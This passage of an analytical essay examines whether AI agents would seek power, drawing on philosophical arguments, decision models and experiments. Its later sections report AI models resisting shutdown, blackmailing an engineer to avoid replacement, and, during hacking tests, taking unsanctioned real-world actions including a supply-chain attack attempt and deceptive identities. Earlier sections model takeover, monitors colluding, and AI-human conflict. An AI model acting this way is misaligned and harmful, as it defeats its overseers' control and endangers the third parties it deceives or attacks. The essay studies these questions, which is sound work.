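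He also distinguishes keeping options open from staying alive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at once.

This result assumes that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values another. Being dead after one round and being dead after two count as separate worlds, so the agent might love one and hate the other. An agent that valued what it could do while alive would presumably see little difference between them.

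The same assumption matters in an exchange that followed Gallow's 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. One reader described an agent that could use its early moves to gain technology and resources, and expected most random goals to favor doing so. Gallow replied that there is a bias toward power-seeking early moves because they are part of more plans, but that those plans also tend to be less predictable, which creates an opposing bias. He did not know which would be stronger.

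The reader answered that the 50:50 result compares complete plans, while the convergence hypothesis is about first moves. In the prize game, any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. The reader also proposed a case without either bias. An agent makes small changes to a fully predictable world, and can first use a move to acquire technology that makes each later change ten times as large without changing the number of actions available. If the values of different worlds are independent, the technology gives the agent no advantage, because it only exchanges one set of random values for another of the same size. If similar worlds tend to have similar values, the technology helps, because the best of several very different worlds will usually be better than the best of several near-copies. Gallow's doubts about technology therefore depend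 partly on assuming that even very similar worlds have independent values.

His work has still changed what defenders of the hypothesis can assume. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite it when they accept that the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation".

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses which branch to take at some points, and chance determines the branch at others. The tree has at least three possible outcomes, and each path ends in one of them. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, so it determines the probability of each outcome. A list of outcomes with their probabilities is called a lottery. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

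His random agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. It is also regular, meaning that every region of possible utility functions, however small, has nonzero probability. Finally, it gives zero probability to the agent liking all outcomes equally. When two options tie, the agent picks between them at random.

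A preference for one kind of option over another is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the favored option as the other, whichever distribution of this sort we use. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the favored option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney defines four ways option X can offer more power than option Y.

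| Kind of power | X offers more power than Y if | A random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y's lotteries, with some to spare, if we relabeled Y's outcomes | at least as likely to choose X |
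| Permuted interiority | X would extend Y's range in every direction if we relabeled Y's outcomes | more likely to choose X |

Suppose X lets an agent pick A, B or C, and Y lets it pick only A or B. A third of random agents like C best, so they will choose X. The rest don't mind which they choose, and half of them will choose X, so two thirds of all agents choose X.

To illustrate interiority, suppose an agent can set the probability of each of three outcomes anywhere from 20% to 50%, and more energy would widen the range to between 10% and 70%. Whatever probabilities it would have chosen before, the extra energy lets it move a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will therefore want the energy.

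Permuted inclusion is weaker because the extra lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's example, the first option is a single lottery that gives A, B and C with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second is a choice between two lotteries, with chances (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents take the first option if they prefer A to B and the second if they prefer B to A, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

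These results give some support to items on the older lists. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains open to it. If it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power as death. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for resources is slightly weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every possible end.

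The results also show that an agent may take risks to gain power. If one option extends another's range of outcomes in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept some small risk of a bad result to get the option with the wider range.

But inclusion requires that different options can lead to the same outcome. In the decisions Gallow considers, each outcome specifies what the agent did, so no option can include another's lotteries. Tarsney himself says that real choices will rarely, if ever, meet the conditions for inclusion or interiority, since most actions close off some possibilities that others leave open.

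### Why no ranking of power covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no score for power can predict, for every pair of options, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a four-outcome version of his example, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and gives each of the other three a 1/3 chance. The other option lets the agent raise an outcome of its choice to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

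An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is only 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome, but 1/2 if it boosts the good one. Some symmetric and regular distributions consist almost entirely of agents very like the first, and others of agents very like the second. A ranking that puts either option first will therefore be wrong for one of these kinds of distribution, and a ranking that treats the options as equal will be wrong for both.

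Tarsney considers one natural score, which takes the highest probability the agent could give to each event (a set of outcomes) and averages these over all events. The two options in this example get the same score, so the score would be useless for predicting what a population of easily pleased agents would do.

We can make a prediction if we assume more about the agent's utilities. The agent prefers to rule out an outcome when its two middling outcomes have a higher combined utility than its best and worst. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens half the time. Gallow's assumption that values are as likely to fall above the average as below it also excludes populations that are mostly easy or mostly hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow such populations, because we may not know how demanding an unknown agent is.

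### When total power is within reach

An agent's choice is easier to predict if one of its options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than a guarantee of its favorite outcome, whether it is easy or hard to please. Real agents will not have quite this much power, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

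Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power. In such a world, seeking power is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. He leaves open how often a random agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off.

The following calculation is an illustration of that question, not a result from his paper. Suppose that the status quo lets an agent choose any of k outcomes, whose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It could instead bid for total power. The bid succeeds with probability p, and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected utility is p. The bid pays if all k outcomes have utilities below p. Each does with probability p, so the share of goals for which the bid pays is

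p × p × … × p = p^k

| Outcomes in the status quo | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | less than 0.1% | 8% | 61% |

The more outcomes the status quo offers, the smaller the share of goals that favor the bid, because the agent is more likely to find an outcome it likes nearly as well as total power. For half of all goals to favor the bid, p must be at least 79% with three outcomes, 93% with ten and 98.6% with fifty. The status quo also includes whatever the agent could gain by cooperating with others.

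How much we can predict also depends on what the agent would lose by failing. If a failed attempt to gain power left the agent where it started, trying would serve nearly every goal, however small the chance of success. So an agent that is confident of winning, or that can try without being caught, is much easier to predict than one that would lose everything if it failed.

### Are random goals a fair model?

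The 22% figure also depends on the distribution we choose to represent our ignorance of the agent's goals. We assumed that utilities were uniform. If we assume instead that their square roots are uniform, low utilities become more common and agents are harder to please. With three outcomes and p = 0.6, 46% of goals would then favor the bid. If we assume that the squares of the utilities are uniform, only 5% would. All three distributions satisfy Tarsney's conditions, and knowing nothing about an agent gives us no reason to pick one over the others.

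Tarsney's symmetry condition also ignores how similar outcomes are, although he does not assume independence. Under this condition, an agent is no more likely to assign similar utilities to two ways of counting sheep than to counting sheep and conquering a galaxy. The large, harmless Dreamland that Thorstad added to the Markov model raises the same difficulty.

We do know something about the goals of trained agents. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* argues that we can base predictions on counting goals only if we have no strong reason to expect a goal of a rarer kind, and that training may provide such a reason. Another reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one our actual training methods produce. Gallow had set this worry aside for the sake of argument, and he ends by calling for empirical work on which desires future AI systems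 are likely to have.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models get their values mostly from the people who wrote the text they learn from. It also criticizes the idea that an intelligent agent has a single overriding goal. If this is right, treating the goals of such systems as a random draw is a poor way to model them. It could overestimate or underestimate how likely they are to seek power, because people write about conquest and also about being content with what they have.

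The agent's choice in the bidding example depends mostly on whether ordinary life can come close to satisfying it. If training gave it a strong liking for an outcome already available, with a utility of 0.97, it would not make any bid with less than a 97% chance of success. But if it valued every paperclip equally, and could make a thousand in the status quo and a billion with total power, the status quo would have a utility of only 0.000001, and the agent would prefer a bid with one chance in 100,000 of success. We cannot learn which kind of agent we have made by drawing utilities at random between 0 and 1.

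The goals of evolved agents aren't random either. Creatures that don't mind dying tend to leave fewer descendants, so most evolved agents probably dislike death more than an agent with random goals would. But many of them may value survival for its own sake. If so, their efforts to stay alive would be weak evidence for the convergence hypothesis that agents will want to survive because survival helps them achieve other goals.

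Thorstad takes Gallow's results to show that we can't make a worrying prediction about power without substantial assumptions about agents. He says we would need to know about their architecture, ability to learn and training environment, among other things. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines language models trained on tasks with checkable answers, says that such criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden".

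In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark replies to Gallow without relying on a distribution over goals. Clark argues that any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent an incentive to avoid being switched off, however common or rare such goals are. The argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected. Clark also concedes that we cannot predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. In the bidding example, every agent would be better off with total power than without it, but whether an agent should try to get it depends on p, on how bad failure would be and on what the agent already has.

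## Does finding power useful mean pursuing it, and at others' expense?

The agent bidding for total power cared only about the outcome, not about what it would have to do to others to reach it. Most agents we know do care what they do to others. Thorstad, for example, would find stolen money useful but still would not rob a bank. He argues that the usual worry about AI requires agents willing to do something far worse.

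Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he does pursue money, which is a form of power. Few people would commit a serious crime to get more of it. Almost nobody sets out to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people wouldn't want to, even apart from their poor chances of success. Goal Pursuit could therefore be true of agents that want no more power than a regular salary provides. A stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with results about as bad as extinction.

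The argument that needs this claim comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set it out in steps in 2021. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans, and this will escalate until humanity loses all control, which will be an existential catastrophe. An AI that secretly took a little extra computing time would be seeking power, but that wouldn't mean humanity would lose control.

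People often try to fill this gap by pointing out that AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones humans would want them to have. Thorstad replies that an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. A catastrophe requires something more extreme. The agent might care far too little about humans losing control, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss, which he calls rapid swamping. An agent that considered human disempowerment as bad as losing a million paperclips would mind it a good deal, but would still take over if doing so yielded a billion.

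Training might produce an agent like that. Stuart Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumors to test its drugs. Milder cases have occurred. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

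Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts they will grow into catastrophic ones. The agents in these examples were simple, whereas a language model has learned from text about nearly everything people know. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence and say whether it would infect everyone to speed up a cancer cure. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

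This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because an excellent planner can understand a moral objection without caring about it. Thorstad notes that a system that aimed to disempower us would not help itself by telling us so. Still, he is right that the convergence hypothesis alone doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Cappelen and colleagues, who are much more worried than he is, combine the hypothesis with the claims that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours and that existing alignment methods have a poor record.

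### Useful compared with what?

So far we have said that power "serves" or "helps" a goal as if this were clear. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argues that the answer undermines Bostrom's claim about acquiring extreme amounts of resources.

On the natural view, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing doesn't always work as the baseline, because sometimes doing nothing is what promotes the goal. Suppose an academic called Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he pesters the department. Doing nothing is then the way to get the job, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing would.

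We might instead compare doing the action with not doing it. Suppose now that a letter to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and that Artie will write to one if not the other. Writing to the chair then guarantees success but doesn't change its probability.

A third option is to compare the probability after the action with the probability just before it. Artie, now employed, wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that Artie will publish regularly, which would give a 95% chance of tenure. There is a 10% chance of publishing now and then, which would give a 75% chance, and a 2% chance of publishing nothing, which would give a 0.1% chance. The overall probability is

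0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

Publishing occasionally would lower this to 0.75, so by this test it would work against tenure. That is absurd when the alternative might be publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in contrast to some other action. Publishing now and then promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If he is right, the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative. To show why this matters, he describes a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to avoid Brett unless we expect him to face exactly that choice.

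An agent with almost any goal would do better with extreme resources than with none. But few agents will have only those two options, and Sharadin remarks that we could ensure this by giving every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. He rejects the worrying claim that almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars is no more useful to him than one dollar, and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse with the million.

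The gum example is a little too convenient, because the man will have his gum in minutes and hardly anything can go wrong. Someone who wanted a forest to survive for a thousand years could nearly always use another firebreak or seed bank, so extra resources would raise the probability of success at least slightly. The same is true of Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Many modest goals may therefore narrowly fail Sharadin's test for whether extra resources make no difference.

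His reply about open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, also applies here. Extreme resources would be useful for such a goal, but trying to acquire them might not be. He would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. Acquiring a vast amount is harder than acquiring a moderate amount, and failing can be more disastrous. So an agent might do better by pursuing a moderate amount, even if it could always use more.

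Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain she counts promotes her goal. Acquiring money or energy would promote a goal only if they were part of what the agent wanted. But this rules out too much, because carrying a ladder to an apple tree would then do nothing to promote the goal of picking apples. As Sharadin says, supporters of this account usually combine it with one based on probability, and then we again have to ask what alternative the action is compared with.

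His argument shows that to predict whether capable agents will seize power, we have to compare the attempt with the best thing they could do instead, rather than compare having power with having nothing. It doesn't show that they will leave power alone.

### When an agent would do better by going rogue

Carlsmith makes this comparison in a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), which is probably the best reply to Thorstad, partly because it concedes so much. He writes that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and that showing an AI has some incentive to seek power is not enough.

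Carlsmith begins with the conditions the agent must meet. It has to make plans, act on them, and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider "going rogue", which means seeking power in ways its makers did not intend. It must care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has no time to benefit from breaking into other computers. He expects companies to build agents that meet most of these conditions, because a good artificial employee would meet them.

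Whether such an agent would go rogue depends on its overall incentives, and here he thinks the case is much less clear. He asks how satisfied the agent is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power (its ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there (its inhibition), and how much it dislikes trying and failing. If S is the value of the best alternative, A the value of the power, I the cost of the inhibition, F the value of failure and p the chance of success, the agent does better by going rogue when

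p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under another name. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose she values her present life at 60, life on the run with the money at 90 and getting caught at 0, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes 10 off the value of success. Attempting the theft is then worth 0.5 × (90 − 10) = 40, which is less than 60, so she doesn't try. She would need a chance of success above 75% for it to be worthwhile. If her dislike of lying and stealing took off 40 instead of 10, she wouldn't do it even if she were certain to succeed.

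Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why so many writers took power-seeking for granted. They imagined a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an agent almost never fails, so it can ignore the consequences of failure. It can also work around most of its inhibitions. If it refuses to lie, for example, it can look for a way to take over without lying. The comparison then reduces to whether A is greater than S, and even a weak form of convergence may make it so.

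This is a strong answer to anyone who relies on an AI having scruples about particular acts, but a weaker one to Thorstad, whose imagined agent objects to the result. An agent that thinks it would be terrible for humans to lose control of their future will value A itself less, whichever path leads there. So it matters a great deal whether training teaches an AI a list of forbidden methods or leads it to care about what happens to people. An AI that cares about people would still be dangerous if something else it wanted outweighed that concern.

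Carlsmith thinks it is "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent could take over easily if AI progress were very fast. He doesn't take this for granted, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch the stronger one. But the AIs that keep watch might have their own reasons to go rogue. They could join the stronger AI's takeover because they share its goals or expect a good deal, or they could each stop obeying independently. He expects humans to depend on a combination of restricting what AIs can do and AIs not wanting to take over. He compares this to preventing crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

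### Is the danger in the plans?

Some people think that this attention to motives misses the point, because the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, and an AI need not have any unusual goal to be dangerous. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger asks us to imagine every plan that someone could write down that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the running of a human mind on a computer. He expects that carrying out one of these plans, picked at random but with shorter plans favored, would very probably kill everybody.

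Alexander Turner, whose theorems are about how many goals favor an action, objects that Bensinger's claim differs from the convergence hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most goals favor similar actions. Bensinger claims that most successful plans for a single hard goal share dangerous features, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Either could be true without the other. Nearly every way to build a brain emulator quickly might involve seizing power stations, even if few agents want to build one. Or most agents might want more energy but have plenty of harmless ways to get it.

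Turner argues that whether either claim holds depends on "AI psychology", his term for anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. He imagines standing in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. If he has only a few minutes, he can't have both, whatever his preferences, but the layout doesn't determine which door he takes.

He applies this to dangerous plans using the idea of an alignment tax, the chance of success that an agent gives up by considering only safe plans. Suppose the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of producing a brain emulator and the best safe plan has a 70% chance. The tax is then 20 percentage points. An agent that cares only about success will choose the first plan, while one that cares enough about people will accept the lower chance. The danger would lie in the task if no safe plan could work,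 as with the task of torturing everyone forever, but any danger would come from the agent if safe plans worked as well as any others.

A reader of Turner's argument replied that a fact about most plans could still be the best simple explanation of what goes wrong. If you slide shut a door between two connected containers of gas, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few of their possible arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked each particle and timed the door's movements could do it in principle, but nobody would explain your failure by the lack of such a device. The reader claimed only that Turner had not shown that AI plans differ from gas particles, not that the two are alike. Another reader objected that "psychology" was a misleading word for what amounts to a probability distribution over ways of behaving.

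The gas comparison works best if developers select AI systems purely for success, because they would then get whatever kind of plan is most common among those that work. It works less well if they also select for how the AI succeeds, as a company does when it rejects a product that completes its tasks by fraud. Turner accepts a weaker conjecture, that training an AI very hard for success might by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

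### Agents that need other agents

In the arguments so far, other people are mainly obstacles or things the agent may happen to care about, but they can also help the agent achieve its goals. Sharadin points out that earlier philosophers used convergent reasons to reach hopeful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, each of us has limited powers and will sometimes need help whatever our goals are, so each of us has reason to want a world in which people help one another.

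The writer Lincoln Cannon (2021) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, in three steps, in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*. The first step, which he calls the Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis, is that we generally can't predict an agent's final goals from its intelligence, although some goals are too complex for some minds and others would destroy any mind that had them. He adds that the more complex an intelligence becomes, the harder its final goals are to predict.

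Cannon's second step is his version of the convergence hypothesis. All intelligences need resources, so their instrumental goals converge on getting them. We have little basis for predicting whether an agent that can get what it needs without anyone's help or permission will harm others in doing so. An agent that needs others has to include their cooperation among its instrumental goals. Cannon concludes that this second agent's conduct is more predictable, which makes the agent more trustworthy.

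According to the Decentralization Hypothesis, if superintelligent agents are safer when they depend on others, we should spread power widely enough that each of them has to cooperate.

This is consistent with Tarsney's finding that we can best predict an agent's pursuit of power when total or nearly total power is within its reach. Cannon's point is that the agent's conduct becomes harder to predict once it has that power. Suppose that the paperclip agent and the forest agent each have a safe chance to take over the world. Both will probably take it, according to Tarsney's result. One will then cover the continents with factories and the other with trees, and someone who didn't know their goals could not say which to expect. Now suppose that neither can take over and that both have to buy electricity from the same town. It is harder to predict how much power each will try to get, but we can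 expect both to pay their bills.

The weak step in Cannon's argument is the one from predictable to trustworthy. Slave owners depended on other people's labor, which gave them a reason to control those people. An agent that needs our help can try to get it by paying, deceiving or threatening us, and the need itself doesn't favor payment. It may also look for a way to stop needing us, because it could lose our help. An agent's dependence on others favors treating them decently when they can refuse, find out if they have been cheated, and take their help elsewhere.

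Cannon responds to the objection that centralized power is fragile and will collapse on its own by saying that it can do more damage in a short time than humanity could survive. Others point out that agents with limited power can still act immorally. He answers that morality is essentially cooperation, so whatever encourages one encourages the other. This is hard to accept, since members of a price-fixing cartel cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Another objection is that breaking up a central power can lead to tribal warfare. He calls that fragmentation, because each tribe may still be centralized internally, and says that real decentralization spreads power throughout a system by design. That may be a fair distinction, but it means his remedy depends on how well someone designs the system.

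An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the work that people do, might not see its needs as we do. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), Maomei Wang argues that an AGI whose model of the world was unlike ours might not seek the kinds of power that the literature emphasizes, or any familiar kind. This weakens the usual argument for catastrophe, but such an agent might also find forms of power that nobody had thought to guard.

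The paper's point counts against Cannon's prediction as well as Bostrom's, although the paper is not about cooperation. We expect the paperclip agent to pay its electricity bill because we assume that it needs the town's electricity and knows that it does. If it understood physics or economics in some way we don't, it might depend on us less than we thought, and we might not notice when it stopped depending on us. Any prediction based on an agent's needs assumes that we have identified those needs correctly.

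### Trade or conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines when cooperation would benefit both humans and AIs. It considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can think strategically and are at least moderately powerful. Under present law, such an AI would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would have good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AI would have reason to resist, as the chess robot did. Resistance would give humans more reason to shut it down, and each side would do best to strike first.

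They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The numbers below are our own illustration. The first in each pair is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans stay peaceful | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stays peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
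| **AI attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the humans are peaceful, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful.

Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that promising the AI a right not to be switched off would help. Humans could not credibly promise to honor that right as AIs grew more capable, and they would lose roughly what the AI gained from it. The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

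One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. People could then make small deals with AIs, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each side would give up something it valued less than what it got, and the gains would build up over many deals. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

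Adding trade changes the payoffs in the table. Suppose trade gives each side an extra 0.2 every year while both stay peaceful, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. Trade is then worth a total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 to each side, which raises the payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4, so an AI that expects the other side to stay peaceful now does better by staying peaceful too.

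But an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. In this version of the game, trade makes peace stable, but war is stable too, so the outcome depends on what each side expects. Let q be the probability that the other side stays peaceful. Staying peaceful is worth 5q, and attacking is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, so peace is better only if q is above 1/2. If trade were worth 0.7 a year, mutual peace would be worth 10, and q would need to be only above 1/7. A valuable trading relationship can therefore survive a lot of suspicion, but trade has to start before either side attacks.

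It also has to stay valuable as AIs improve. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, humans could have something to sell for longer than many people expect, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either solve 100 research problems or make 10 deliveries, while a person can solve one problem or make five deliveries. The AI is better at both, but it gives up solving 10 problems for each delivery it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. If the AI solves five problems for the person in exchange for each delivery, both gain.

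The principle shows that both sides can gain from trading, but not that the AI gains more by trading than by taking what the person has. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run a second AI, that AI would make twice as many deliveries as the person and do research when there was nothing to deliver. This would raise the AI's payoff in the table for attacking a peaceful partner. If that payoff rose from 4 to 8 while mutual peace was worth 5, the AI would again do better by attacking, whatever it expected humans to do.

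Salib and Goldstein do not claim that private rights would prevent every conflict. They recognize the worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power, but argue that where the rights made any difference, the expected effect would be good. There is little other formal modeling of the problem to compare with theirs. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a 2025 post about their work, observes that researchers have studied games between AIs much more than games between humans and AGIs.

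The case for trade is strongest for an AI that is powerful enough to have something to offer but too weak to win a war without heavy losses. It also depends on the AI obeying the courts that enforce its contracts. Once the AI could ignore a judgment against it, even a small contract would be no easier to enforce than a peace treaty.

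## Do today's AI systems seek power without being asked to?

Part of the dispute over Goal Pursuit is empirical. Language models now work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps, so researchers can give a model a modest task, leave some extra power within its reach and see what it does.

A result counts as evidence for the convergence hypothesis if the model takes a step that increases its power, the step helps with its task, and nobody asked for it. Suppose a company tells a model to fix a broken web page, and the model first searches for the administrator's password. That would count, unless something else explains it better. The instructions may have been so vague that a reasonable employee would have thought the search was allowed. The model may have treated the situation as a game. Or it may have imitated machines in its training text, whether or not the password was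 useful for the task.

### Shutdown and replacement

Russell's remark about fetching coffee suggests that a model with an unfinished task has a reason to stay on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, tested whether language models resist shutdown. The models used a command to fetch one question after another. Partway through, the researchers told them that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

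Some models resisted shutdown, which suggests that some leading systems may already do so in some situations. But the paper notes that most of the results for the other twelve models could well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such findings can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe.

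The models that resisted shutdown may have been trying only to finish their task. They had questions left to answer and a script that would stop them, so giving the questions more weight than the warning would be enough to explain their resistance. Researchers could test this by announcing the shutdown after the last question. Staying on would then not help with the task, so a model that still resisted would need some other motive.

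*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional businesses. Anthropic gave them harmless business goals and let them read sensitive information and send emails on their own. The study varied the models' motive for acting against the business. In some runs the business planned to replace the model with an updated version, and in others the business's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the business when, according to Anthropic, that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

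One of those acts was blackmail. Willison's blog post about the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an earlier version of the scenario from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report its developer published with the model. In it, emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

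The study's control condition is more informative than the blackmail. The models did not misbehave when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, but either one alone was enough to produce some misbehavior. The convergence hypothesis easily explains the effect of a goal conflict, since a model with a goal has reason to stop the business from abandoning it. The effect of the threat is harder to explain, because an updated version could presumably carry on the same work, and Bostrom's argument gives an agent little reason to prefer its own survival to that of a replacement equally committed to its goal. The models may have doubted that the replacement would be as committed, and they may also have been imitating a familiar kind of story.

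There is some direct evidence that models notice when a scenario is contrived. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, quotes Google DeepMind research which found that its Gemini model behaved less ethically when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle. In one case Gemini reasoned that the "solution" was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle". A model that reasons like this is looking for the answer it thinks the puzzle's author had in mind, so we learn little about what it would do to a real engineer.

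### Overreach on difficult tasks

Tests of hacking ability have produced evidence that depends less on a contrived story. In a typical test, the model must break into a target the testers provide and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, models taking two such tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond the target. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports that across 122 attempts the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organizations.

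In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that models did sometimes compromise outside systems elsewhere that month.

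Nobody had asked the models to take these steps, which would have given them control of something they lacked and brought them closer to the flag. But the institute is unsure how well the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI then built a safer version of the situation to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Other language models simulated everything that Astra could reach, so it could do no harm. Astra was given a difficult challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took out-of-scope action in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions to a project to gain trust before offering malicious code. When the instructions ruled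 out internet access more explicitly, Astra took out-of-scope action in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

So clearer instructions would have prevented most of this conduct, but the ambiguity doesn't explain why the model left the challenge in the first place. It apparently did so because an attack elsewhere might yield the flag, which is the kind of reasoning that the convergence hypothesis describes. In Carlsmith's terms, the explicit rule increased the model's inhibition without changing what it stood to gain.

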